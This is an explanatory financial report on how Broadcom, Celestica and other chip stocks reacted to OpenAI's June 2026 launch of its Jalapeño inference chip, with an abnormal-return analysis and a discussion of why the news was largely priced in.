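# Stock market reaction to the launch of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

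## What OpenAI, Broadcom and Celestica announced

Jalapeño is the first chip OpenAI has designed for its own use. It runs large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI unveiled it on June 24, 2026 together with Broadcom, an American chip company that helped turn the design into a working chip. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, builds the servers around it. Shares of Broadcom and Celestica rose slightly in early trading that day, while chip stocks as a group slipped slightly. The companies disclosed very few numbers, which limited what investors could learn from the news.

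### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Engineers train a language model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. The trained model then answers requests with its weights fixed, which is called inference. Training is done in large, separate runs, but inference happens every time somebody sends a message, so its cost rises with use.

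OpenAI's later post *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes two stages in answering a message. In prefill, the system reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the speed at which data arrives from memory matters more. A chip with plenty of arithmetic power can therefore spend much of decode waiting for data.

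Companies do training and inference on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The most widely used are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. A custom chip is an accelerator designed for one customer's workloads. Engineers call such chips ASICs, short for application-specific integrated circuits, and Broadcom calls its own XPUs. Examples include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. According to Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI and Broadcom’s AI chip has a name*, all four companies rely on experienced partners such as Broadcom or Marvell for design help and on outside factories for manufacturing.

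GPUs are appealing because they can do many kinds of work. Nvidia's Rubin chips handle both training and inference, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (Deutscher, 2026), while Jalapeño does only inference. A custom chip can omit whatever its one customer doesn't need, but that customer has to recover the design cost from its own use of the chip.

OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people, so even a tiny saving on each answer adds up. In the Reuters report *OpenAI unveils custom chip it designed with Broadcom*, Cherney (2026) gave two motives for in-house chips: lower cost and an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), described the second in terms of bargaining power, writing in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that a credible choice of suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline".

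*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that data-center power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, because a new grid connection takes far longer to get than new chips. If a building's power supply is fixed, a chip that produces 50% more tokens per watt lets the owner serve 50% more requests. OpenAI therefore led with performance per watt rather than raw speed.

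### The June 24 announcement

OpenAI and Broadcom published versions of the same announcement. OpenAI (2026) described Jalapeño as a new design for inference rather than an adaptation of an older accelerator. It said engineering samples, early units for testing, were running models in the lab, including the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at the clock speed and power planned for production. OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, followed by data centers at "gigawatt scale" with Microsoft and other partners, and several more generations of the chip.

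OpenAI made the boldest claim, writing that early tests showed performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". It gave no figure and didn't name the chip it had compared Jalapeño with. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, sounded more modest when he told Cherney in an interview that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs. Both statements can be true, since a chip may match a rival's speed while drawing less power, but investors had no way to check either.

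Broadcom (2026) also words a couple of claims more cautiously than OpenAI does. Its opening summary calls performance per watt "better", leaving the word "substantially" for further down, and says the design cycle "may be" the fastest ever, whereas OpenAI says it believes it is. Broadcom's text ends with a long legal warning about forward-looking statements. Broadcom is probably more cautious because it is a listed company, and securities law covers what it tells investors.

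"Gigawatt scale" refers to the electric power that the AI hardware draws. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a data center that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* (2025). Shan and colleagues describe a rack of 128 Jalapeño accelerators that stands beside a rack of ordinary processors, and they put the pair's power draw at roughly 160 kilowatts. One gigawatt would run about 6,250 such pairs, or 800,000 Jalapeño chips, before any allowance for cooling. OpenAI and Broadcom had agreed on ten gigawatts in October 2025.

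In the announcement, Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centers "beginning in 2026", but OpenAI expected substantial volume only in 2027 and was targeting 2029 for all ten gigawatts, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). By late August, the company was talking of a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues gave the next goal as 100 megawatts, a tenth of a gigawatt, and expected most of the production scheduled for 2027 to come at the end of that year. For investors valuing the suppliers in June, the announcement therefore concerned sales a year or more away.

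The announcement also left unclear who would use the chip. OpenAI wrote that Jalapeño can work with all large language models, not only its own. Anton Shilov, in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, thought this might allow sales to other companies. Cherney, however, reported that only OpenAI would use the chips and the servers, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* treats the chip as "captive silicon", meaning that its owner keeps it for itself. If so, Jalapeño can reduce what OpenAI buys from Nvidia for inference, but it gives Nvidia's other customers nothing to switch to. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training.

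### Who does what

OpenAI did the core design, using what it knows about the models it runs and plans to run. Broadcom handles silicon implementation, which means turning the architecture into a physical layout of transistors and wires that a factory can produce. Cherney notes that firms such as Broadcom and Marvell have skills and intellectual property for this work that are hard to replicate in-house, which is why even Google and Amazon hire them.

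TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process. The companies gave no dimensions, but Shilov estimated from their photographs that the main piece of silicon measures about 840 square millimeters, close to the largest that current chipmaking machines can print in one piece. Six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast and scarce kind that AI accelerators need, sit around it. Broadcom buys this kind of memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

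Broadcom also supplies the networking. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so OpenAI spreads them over many chips, which constantly exchange data through Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips. In the rack that Shan and colleagues describe, the 128 accelerators share eight trays of switches, which probably hold ten Tomahawk 6 chips in total. Up to 16 racks can join into one system of 2,048 accelerators. Broadcom reports revenue from custom chips and AI networking chips together as AI semiconductor revenue, and a Jalapeño rack contains both.

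Celestica worked with OpenAI on the system's design and builds the boards and racks: 16 trays with eight accelerators each, the switch trays, the copper cabling that links them, and the companion rack of ordinary processors.

Broadcom trades on Nasdaq under the symbol AVGO, and Celestica trades in New York and Toronto. TSMC, Microsoft and the two memory makers are also listed, but they are so large, and sell so much else, that a first-generation chip for one customer would hardly affect their share prices.

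OpenAI was not publicly traded at the time of the launch. On June 8, about two weeks earlier, it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put its valuation at $852 billion. Such a filing makes a listing possible but does not guarantee one, as Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) explained. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI had moved the offering to the first half of 2027.

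OpenAI had the most to gain from cheaper inference, but its shares were not publicly traded, so investors who liked the news had to buy shares in its suppliers, Broadcom and Celestica. Those companies gain if OpenAI orders a lot of hardware and pays well for it, whereas OpenAI gains if the chip lowers its costs.

### Nine months to tape-out

OpenAI wrote that Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. In the summary of the same text, it overstated this as "from design to production in nine months". OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in late August.

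Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring for the team in the middle of 2024 to tape-out in November 2025. This is compatible with the nine-month figure, which has a later starting point. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) recorded a timeline that OpenAI's engineers showed in August at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design. They had an architecture concept in late 2024. The nine months run from the first RTL, the code in which engineers describe a chip's logic, to tape-out in late 2025, so they exclude recruiting the team and working out the basic architecture.

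Shilov says designing an ASIC from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. Sixteen months is faster than that, though by a much smaller margin than nine months would be, and it's unclear whether the usual figure includes hiring. OpenAI credits its own AI models with speeding up parts of the work. Greg Brockman, its president, told CNBC that the size of the effect "was very surprising to us", as All About Circuits reported. Shilov adds that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which may also explain some of the speed. Broadcom's shareholders should prefer this second explanation, because it makes the company harder to replace.

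The main milestone, the tape-out, was already seven months old by June 24, and Shan and colleagues recall that rumors of it had been circulating for a while. The lab results were more recent, but their timing is uncertain. By Shan and colleagues' account, the engineers had spent only three months with silicon by late August, which would put the first samples in the lab around late May. But OpenAI's timeline at Hot Chips shows its coding software running in early 2026. Either way, the "early testing" behind the efficiency claim took place within months of the first samples arriving.

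### What the companies left out

To turn the launch into a new earnings forecast for Broadcom or Celestica, an analyst would have needed figures that neither version of the announcement contains:

- The price of a chip or of a finished rack, and how the money divides among Broadcom, TSMC, the memory makers and Celestica.
- The number of chips that OpenAI will take in 2026 or any later year. "Gigawatt scale" is the only hint of size.
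- The value of any order. The partners had kept the financial terms of their October 2025 agreement private as well, as RTÉ reported at the time. Broadcom had reportedly demanded that Microsoft guarantee to buy 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*, but neither company mentioned such a guarantee on June 24.
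- Benchmark figures, including which rival chips OpenAI had tested against, on what tasks and under what conditions. OpenAI promised a technical report "in the coming months" and published its first measurements on August 25, two months after investors had to decide what the chip was worth.

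## How the shares moved on June 24, 2026

Broadcom's shares closed at $381.30 on launch day, $1.15 or 0.30% higher than the day before. They had been up by more than twice as much that morning, and by the next day's close the remaining gain was gone. Celestica gained more than Broadcom in the morning. A search found no closing prices for Celestica or Nvidia on June 23, 24 or 25, so it is unclear whether Celestica kept any of its gain.

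### From the morning to the close

At 10:44 a.m. New York time, 74 minutes after the market opened, Broadcom was up 0.8%, Celestica was up 3.2%, and the iShares Semiconductor fund, which holds a basket of chip stocks, was down 0.4%, according to Barron's. These are intraday moves, measured from the previous day's close to that moment rather than to the day's close.

Google Finance's *Broadcom Inc* (2026) showed Broadcom at $382.28 before the market opened. The quote has no timestamp, so it may come from before or after the announcement. By 3:16 p.m. the gain had turned into a loss, with the shares near $378, according to Moadel's *Which AI Accelerator Stock Has Dominated in 2026* (2026). *Broadcom*, a note on the chip by the research firm Morningstar, called the shares "flat intraday", also without giving a time. The price crossed the previous close at least twice that day, so this was probably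 true at several moments. MarketBeat's *Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026) gives the day's high, low and close.

Broadcom has 4.76 billion shares, according to Google Finance, so it was worth $1.81 trillion at the June 23 close of $380.15. Each $1 rise in the share price adds $4.76 billion to its market value.

| Broadcom on June 24 | Price | Change from June 23 close | Change in market value |
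|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open (no time given) | $382.28 | +0.56% | +$10 billion |
| 10:44 a.m. | about $383 | +0.8% | +$14 billion |
| Day's high | $388.74 | +2.3% | +$41 billion |
| 3:16 p.m. | about $378 | −0.6% | −$10 billion |
| Day's low | $376.96 | −0.8% | −$15 billion |
| Close | $381.30 | +0.30% | +$5.5 billion |

Broadcom's high and low were $11.78 apart, about ten times the day's final change. Depending on when they checked the price, reporters could have written that Jalapeño sent Broadcom up 2% or that Broadcom fell on the news. The 10:44 figure likewise reflects only one moment in the day's trading.

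Broadcom fell 3.06% on June 23, the day before the launch. At least one later account, *Broadcom Near a Reset Multiple* (Asuncion, 2026), gives the wrong day, saying that Broadcom "dipped roughly 3%" on June 24 because of weakness across chip stocks. Asuncion probably took the number from the wrong row of a price table.

On June 25 Broadcom fell 0.63% to $378.91, $1.24 below its price before the announcement. It fell another 3.67% on June 26.

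### A bad week for chip stocks

Chip stocks fell sharply the day before the launch. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the usual gauge for the sector, fell 7.87% on June 23, its biggest drop since June 5, according to *芯片股拖累纳斯达克100指数收跌3.3% 美光科技跌超13%* (2026), a bulletin from China's National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The memory makers Micron and SanDisk each lost more than 13%. TSMC, which manufactures Jalapeño, fell more than 6%, and Nvidia fell 4.15%. Nvidia's drop can't have been a reaction to the Jalapeño announcement, which OpenAI and Broadcom made on June 24.

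Broadcom's loss that Tuesday was relatively small, but its shares had already fallen 4.67% on Monday. Over the two days they fell 7.6%, from $411.35 to $380.15. Celestica was down 6.6% at one point on Tuesday (MarketBeat, 2026).

Wednesday, June 24, was much calmer. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 0.4% and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.1%, according to Associated Press' *US stocks end mixed, weighed down by more losses for tech giants* (2026). Nearly two out of three stocks in the S&P 500 rose, but a few very large technology companies pulled the index down, especially Microsoft, which fell 2.3%. Oracle fell 4.6%. The report quoted Jason Vaillancourt, a strategist at the investment firm Columbia Threadneedle, who thought AI investment was starting to "collide with market discipline". If many investors agreed, it was a bad week to announce another very expensive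 plan for AI data centers, even one meant to lower the cost of each answer.

Marvell, Broadcom's main rival in custom chips, was down 5% on Wednesday afternoon. It may have fallen so much further than Broadcom partly because its shareholders had far larger profits to take. By Moadel's figures, Marvell had risen 218% since the start of the year and Broadcom only 10%. Some investors may also have sold Marvell because Jalapeño strengthened its rival, but they had known since October 2025 that OpenAI was working with Broadcom.

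### Subtracting the sector's move

A share can rise on good news about the company or simply because similar shares are rising. To separate the two, analysts calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's move that is left after they subtract what the market or sector would explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × sector return)

Beta measures how much a share usually moves when its sector moves. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically gains 1.5% when the sector gains 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the sector doesn't move, and it is normally close to zero. Analysts estimate both from several months of daily prices before the event, so the event can't affect the estimates.

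The simple version sets alpha to zero and beta to one, which leaves only a subtraction. With the readings from 10:44 a.m.:

- Broadcom: 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 percentage points
- Celestica: 3.2 − (−0.4) = 3.6 percentage points

Both companies were therefore doing better than chip stocks as a group. For Broadcom, 1.2 points were worth about $22 billion in market value. Celestica is far smaller, with a market value of $42.9 billion at the close on June 18 (Google, 2026). Its 3.6 points were worth roughly $1.5 billion, or a little less allowing for its fall on June 23.

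The simple version is crude, but a more accurate beta would hardly change these results because the sector moved so little that morning. Broadcom's abnormal return would be 1.0 points instead of 1.2 if its true beta were 0.5, and Celestica's would be 4.0 points instead of 3.6 if its true beta were 2.

The choice of benchmark matters more. The iShares fund holds Broadcom itself, so comparing Broadcom with the fund slightly understates any gain specific to Broadcom. Celestica makes servers and networking equipment rather than chips, so a chip fund is only a rough guide to how its shares would have moved without the launch. Compared with Marvell alone, Broadcom was ahead by more than four percentage points on Wednesday afternoon, even though its own price had fallen.

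By the close, Broadcom's lead over the market had shrunk to about half of what the morning figures suggested, or less. Google Finance lists a beta of 1.21 for Broadcom, and published betas usually compare a share with the whole market rather than its sector. At that beta, the S&P 500's 0.1% fall would account for a fall of about 0.12% in Broadcom. The share instead rose 0.30%, so its abnormal return for the day was about 0.4 percentage points, or $7 billion to $8 billion in market value. Measured against the Nasdaq with a beta of one, it was 0.7 points.

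### Compared with an ordinary day

In June 2026, Broadcom's shares moved by far more than 1.2 points on an average day. Over the 17 trading days from May 29 to June 23, they rose or fell by an average of 4.2% a day, according to MarketBeat's table. Without the two days of heavy losses after Broadcom published its results in early June, the average is still 3.4%, or about $60 billion of market value. On June 23, Broadcom lost $57 billion, ten times what it gained on the day of the launch.

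Broadcom's closing move of 0.30% on June 24 was its smallest on any trading day between May 29 and June 29. Investors traded 29.8 million Broadcom shares that day, close to the average of 30.1 million given by Google Finance. If the launch had changed many large investors' minds about the company, they would probably have traded more than usual, even if their buying and selling had balanced out.

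Broadcom's abnormal return on the morning of the launch should be compared with its abnormal returns on other days, since part of its usual swing comes from the sector. On June 18 the Philadelphia index rose 6.4%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, and Broadcom rose 4.70%, so its abnormal return by the simple method was −1.7 points. On June 23 it was +4.8 points, because Broadcom fell much less than the index. Some of the difference between the two days probably reflects a beta below one. If Broadcom usually moved about 0.73% for each 1% move in the index, as it did on June 18, its abnormal return on June 23 would be +2.7 points. That is still more than double the figure for the morning of the launch, and it came a day before OpenAI and Broadcom announced anything.

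Celestica's 3.6-point morning gain was well within the range of an ordinary day for its shares. *Celestica Inc. (CLS) Historical Data* (2026), a table on Investing.com, lists their daily moves in Toronto from July 13 to August 12. The average move was about 5%, and the shares moved by more than 3.6% on more than half of the days. The comparison is imperfect because this period came after the launch and may have been more turbulent than June. Relative to each company's usual daily move, Celestica's gain was roughly twice as large as Broadcom's.

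Nvidia's share price is steadier, but it still moved by about 2% on an average day between June 30 and July 30, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026). Even with a closing price for June 24, a fall of about 1% because of Jalapeño would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement.

By a common rule of thumb, a move is unusual if it is more than about two standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average. For Broadcom's daily moves before the launch, again without the two days after the results, it was about 3.7%, so an unusual move would be more than roughly 7%, or about $135 billion. Subtracting the sector's move would lower this threshold, though probably not to 1.2 points.

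One day of prices can therefore show whether Jalapeño's launch had a large effect on Broadcom's shares, but not whether it had a small one. The launch clearly did not lead investors to value Broadcom 10% or 15% more highly on June 24 than the day before, unless equally large bad news hid the effect, and there is no sign of any. But the daily prices would look much the same whether the launch had added $20 billion to investors' valuation of Broadcom or nothing.

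Minute-by-minute prices would help show whether the announcement moved Broadcom's shares. If the shares had jumped within a few minutes of it and other chip stocks had not, chance would be a much less plausible explanation. Even then, the jump would reflect only what surprised investors, because whatever they had expected was already in the price before June 24.

### What else could have moved the shares

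The most plausible alternative explanation is a rebound from the previous day's rout. Investors often buy back into shares after a steep fall. Terzo (2026) reported in *Live Nasdaq Composite* that before the market opened on June 24, Micron was up about 4%, SanDisk nearly 3%, and Intel and Qualcomm more than 1%. All four had fallen heavily on Tuesday. Celestica had been down 6.6% that day. If it closed near that level, its 3.2% gain would have recovered slightly less than half the loss. Broadcom's 0.8% gain recovered about a quarter of its Tuesday loss.

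The main evidence against a rebound is the chip fund, which was down 0.4% at 10:44 a.m., so chip stocks as a group were no longer rebounding by then. Individual shares may still have been. The abnormal-return formula subtracts the sector's return on the same day but doesn't account for how far each share fell the day before, so part of Celestica's 3.6 points may be a recovery from its own drop on Tuesday.

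Nvidia held its annual shareholder meeting on June 24, and Terzo wrote that it had put the whole AI supply chain "in focus". The meeting is a weak explanation for the moves in Broadcom and Celestica, the two companies that built Jalapeño. Shareholder meetings mostly deal with votes on directors and pay, and Terzo's list of related companies to watch included Micron, SanDisk, Palantir and TSMC but not Broadcom or Celestica. Analysts' opinions may have mattered about as much. That morning the bank UBS raised its price target for AMD, another maker of AI chips, from $470 to $670, while the brokerage Seaport stood by its advice to sell Nvidia because it thought the financing of AI data centers was coming under strain.

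Brent crude oil fell 3.8%, which eased worries about inflation, and US government bond yields also fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 6/24/2026* (2026). These declines may help explain why most stocks rose, but not why Broadcom outperformed other chip stocks.

Micron was due to publish its results after the market closed, which Terzo called the "defining event" of the session. Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, so its sales are a good indication of demand for AI hardware. Investors had reason to buy or sell chip stocks on Wednesday depending on the results they expected. Most of the effect should have shown up across the sector, and the abnormal return already subtracts sector-wide moves.

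Micron's results were very strong. Its shares rose more than 15% on June 25, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as mega-cap tech weakness offsets chip rally* (2026), and several other AI stocks recovered, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/25/2026* (2026). Broadcom fell 0.63% that day. If hopes for Micron had lifted Broadcom on Wednesday, Broadcom would probably have risen further once those hopes came true, so Micron probably had little to do with Broadcom's small gain.

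On June 25, Qualcomm announced that it would expand from smartphones into chips and servers for data centers, and its shares rose about 3.7%. The rally in chip stocks must have helped, so the gain is only loosely comparable to the market's reaction to Jalapeño. But Qualcomm also gave investors a target of $15 billion in new revenue, whereas OpenAI and Broadcom had given them no sales figure.

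## Why Broadcom's shares moved so little

By the launch on June 24, 2026, investors already knew most of what mattered about OpenAI's chip, though not its name. OpenAI and Broadcom had announced the ten-gigawatt programme in October 2025, and three weeks before the launch Hock Tan told analysts that Broadcom had delivered the silicon. Broadcom's shares had also fallen by a fifth since the start of June, mostly for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, and some investors doubted that custom chips would be as profitable as they had hoped.

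### What "priced in" means

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, so news moves the price only to the extent that the news differs from what they expected. Investors have priced in an event when the share price already reflects their expectation of it. A company's shares can therefore stay flat after excellent news, or fall sharply after record sales if investors expected even more.

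They are rarely certain, so they pay for part of it. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the arithmetic is:

change in company value = value of the event × change in its probability

When investors already expect good news, a company's shares gain much less if it is confirmed than they lose if it falls through. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the OpenAI programme would be worth $150 billion to Broadcom's shareholders if it went ahead in full, and investors give it a 90% chance. Broadcom's market value would then already include $135 billion for the programme, and news that removed all doubt would add the remaining $15 billion. For a company worth about $1.8 trillion, that is a gain of 0.8%, or about $3 a share. If OpenAI cancelled the programme instead, Broadcom would lose $135 billion, or 7.5% of its value.

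The launch didn't remove all doubt, either. Working samples in a lab made it more likely that the chip would perform as intended, but OpenAI still had to get it into production, find power for it and pay for it. If the launch raised the odds of success from 90% to 93%, the gain would be $4.5 billion, or 0.25%. Broadcom's shares actually closed up 0.30%. The match is a coincidence, since the shares move by far more than that on most days for no clear reason. But even an investor who believed in the programme had no reason to expect a big jump.

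### What investors already knew

Investors first bid up Broadcom's shares on reports of an order that OpenAI hadn't placed. In September 2025, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan told analysts that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of custom chips, and people familiar with the matter named OpenAI as the buyer. The shares rose 9.4% in a day, adding $135 billion to Broadcom's market value, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Tan had also raised the company's forecasts, so the supposed OpenAI order can't explain the whole rise. In December, Tan said the customer was Anthropic, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*.

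The real OpenAI deal came on October 13, 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced ten gigawatts of accelerators of its own design. Broadcom would install the racks from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029. The two companies had signed a term sheet for the racks, which sets out the main terms before a final contract. Broadcom's shares soared as investors bet on hundreds of billions of dollars in new revenue (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025). OpenAI expected to keep burning cash until around the end of the decade, and neither company explained how it would pay.

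Reports of Broadcom's gain that day range from 7% in early trading to 13%. The shares closed up 9.9% at $356.70, according to The Edge Singapore, which fits the previous close of $324.63 given in *Broadcom’s AI Expansion With OpenAI Raises Growth Potential but Valuation Risks* (2025). At their highest they were up about 11%, according to Bass and Ghaffary. The 13% figure appears in a social media post by StockMarket.News (2025), time-stamped 13:11. If that is universal time, the post went up at 9:11 a.m. in New York, before the market opened, and probably used a pre-market price.

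The gain added more than $150 billion to Broadcom's market value, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI-Broadcom Agreement Sends Shares of Chipmaker Soaring* (2025). But a key index of chipmakers also rose nearly 5% that day, after trade tensions between the US and China had eased following a steep fall in the market, as Bloomberg's *Stock Buyers Drive Biggest S&P 500 Rally Since May* (2025) reported. Subtracting the sector's move leaves an abnormal return of about five percentage points, or roughly $75 billion. If the deal raised investors' estimate of the odds of a full programme from 40% to 90%, a $75 billion gain would imply that they valued the programme at $150 billion. Nobody knows what odds investors actually assumed, but the figure in the illustration is at least plausible.

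In October, investors learned how many chips OpenAI wanted and by when. The June announcement was mostly about the chip itself and gave no new total.

Between those two dates, Tan gave analysts several updates on OpenAI. In December 2025, he said Broadcom didn't expect meaningful revenue from the contract in 2026, according to Financial Modeling Prep's *Broadcom shares drop as margin concerns and OpenAI timing overshadow earnings beat*. VectorShift's *2025 Q4 summary* of the same call describes the ten gigawatts as an "alignment" for 2027 to 2029, which sounds much looser than an order. In March 2026, Tan expected OpenAI to deploy more than one gigawatt of its first-generation chips in 2027, according to Invezz's *Broadcom stock jumps 5% as CEO sees AI chip revenue topping $100B* (2026).

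The most important update came on Broadcom's June 3 earnings call (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). Tan said Broadcom had "delivered silicon" to OpenAI, that production was on track for late 2026, and that there was a "contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027". Investors could learn more about Broadcom's likely sales to OpenAI from that call than from the launch announcement three weeks later.

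| Date | What investors learned | Broadcom's shares |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A customer widely taken to be OpenAI had ordered more than $10 billion of chips | +9.4% |
| October 13, 2025 | OpenAI wanted ten gigawatts by the end of 2029 | +9.9% |
| December 12, 2025 | OpenAI would bring little revenue in 2026, and AI sales were squeezing margins | down more than 11% during the day |
| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI would deploy over one gigawatt in 2027, and Broadcom expected AI revenue above $100 billion | about +5% |
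| June 4, 2026 | OpenAI had its silicon and a 1.3-gigawatt commitment for 2027, but Broadcom left its forecast for fiscal 2027 unchanged | −12.6% |
| June 24, 2026 | The chip had a name and ran models in the lab | +0.30% |

All the large moves came on days when investors were reacting to news about orders, revenue or margins. Most of those days also brought news about Broadcom's other customers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI.

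### The sell-off after the June results

Broadcom's shares closed at a record $481.57 on June 2. The company published its results after the market closed on June 3, and the next day the shares fell 12.6% to $418.91. They fell further on June 5. The June 4 drop alone cut Broadcom's market value by roughly $287 billion, about fifty times what it gained on the day of the launch. Other chip stocks also fell on June 4, but the S&P 500 rose 0.41%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed amid tech pullback* (2026), so Broadcom's own news must explain most of the drop.

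The results were strong. Broadcom (2026) reported that revenue had risen 48% from a year earlier to $22.2 billion and AI semiconductor revenue 143% to $10.8 billion, more than it had forecast. But investors had priced in more than a good quarter. The shares had climbed 55% since the end of March, according to *Why Broadcom crash could be buying opportunity* (Evans, 2026).

One disappointment was Broadcom's forecast of $16 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for the next quarter, when some analysts had expected $17.2 billion, according to Diaz (2026), in *Broadcom Stock Is Down 26% From Its High*. Its total revenue forecast of $29.4 billion beat the $28.53 billion that analysts expected, according to the Miami Herald's *Citi maintains Broadcom stock price target after post-earnings selloff*. The difference came largely from software, where Broadcom expected revenue to jump 31%. Investors had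 bid up the shares for Broadcom's AI growth, so the extra software revenue did little to make up for the lower AI forecast.

Tan also kept Broadcom's March forecast of "in excess of $100 billion" in AI semiconductor revenue for fiscal 2027. Several analysts on the call seemed to think this was too low. Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan asked whether Broadcom's AI orders through the end of fiscal 2027 came to $200 billion or more. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen pointed out that the ten gigawatts Broadcom planned to ship to all its customers in 2027 implied revenue far above $100 billion. Tan told Sur that the company wasn't trying to update its 2027 guidance every quarter. If investors had already assumed that the forecast would rise, leaving it unchanged would have disappointed them.

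Broadcom also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, to fall from 77.1% to about 74%. Its software has a gross margin of 93% and its chips about 70%, so the average falls as chips make up more of its sales. Kirsten Spears, the outgoing finance chief, added that custom chips earn less than networking chips.

Jalapeño belongs to the part of Broadcom's business that lowers its margin. According to the Miami Herald article, AI revenue would rise from about 30% of total revenue to roughly 38%, but Spears said it was already 49%. The lower figures probably refer to custom chips alone. Networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue in the quarter, which leaves about $6.5 billion for custom chips, or 29% of Broadcom's total revenue.

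Broadcom's profits were set to grow despite the lower gross margin. Gross profit would rise 27%, from $17.1 billion (77.1% of $22.2 billion in revenue) to $21.8 billion (74% of $29.4 billion). Operating costs were barely growing, so Broadcom expected its operating margin, which also deducts research and overheads, to stay at 67%. Operating profit would then rise by about a third, in line with revenue. *Broadcom shares fall as margin warning sparks AI payoff worries* (Kachwala and Jose, 2025) attributes December's fall of more than 11% to investors' worries about a similar warning. Investors may have been worried that, beyond the next quarter, operating costs couldn't shrink much further as a share of revenue, so falling gross margins would start to reduce the operating margin too.

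### The analysts who said to buy

Several banks told their clients that the sell-off was a mistake. Citi kept its buy rating and its price target of $500, which was 19% above the closing price on June 4, and called the fall "an enhanced buying opportunity". It argued that stable operating margins offset the lower gross margin. Deutsche Bank raised its target from $430 to $515, or about 23 times the earnings it forecast for 2027. It thought Tan was being conservative and expected AI revenue of $125 billion in fiscal 2027 and $190 billion the year after. Morgan Stanley, which still preferred Nvidia to Broadcom, raised its Broadcom target from $485 to $502. It argued that investors had bid up almost every chip company with some data-center business, which left Nvidia and Broadcom looking cheap by comparison.

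Deutsche Bank's case depends on Tan having set a forecast that Broadcom would easily beat, and there was some evidence that he had. Customers had placed more than $30 billion of AI orders during the quarter, nearly three times what Broadcom shipped, and Tan said orders now gave the company a view into 2028.

The main argument against buying the shares was that some of Broadcom's customers might struggle to pay. On the June call, Tan announced a scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the intended users. Tan said it was for AI developers who "otherwise might have difficulty getting access" to Broadcom's technology. The scheme helps Broadcom sell chips, but it also makes part of its future revenue depend on outside investors continuing to lend. Citi itself warned that Google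 accounted for an estimated 35–40% of Broadcom's sales, and Tan expected Google to use other suppliers as well.

So far the buyers have lost money. Broadcom was 9% below its June 4 close by June 23, the day before the launch, and 22% below it on November 30, when it closed at $327.08 (EconoTimes, *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results*, 2026). Price targets are usually set for a year ahead, so the banks could still be right, but the shares would have to rise by more than 50% to reach even the banks' lowest target.

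### Expected news or doubtful profits?

Broadcom's shares may have moved little because investors already expected the launch, or because they doubted that OpenAI's orders would earn Broadcom much money. We can't tell which from the closing price on June 24, since both explanations could produce the same price. For example, Broadcom would gain $4.5 billion in value if investors valued the programme at $150 billion and the launch raised its odds of success by three percentage points, or if they valued it at only $30 billion and the launch raised its odds by 15 points.

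Investors had doubts about Broadcom. They had sold the stock heavily after two margin warnings in six months, and nobody outside the companies knew what OpenAI would pay per chip or where it would find the money. But these doubts were weeks or months old by June 24, so the share price already reflected them too. They help explain why Broadcom traded at about $380 that week rather than $480, but not why it barely moved when OpenAI unveiled the chip, unless the launch also contained important news that investors disregarded.

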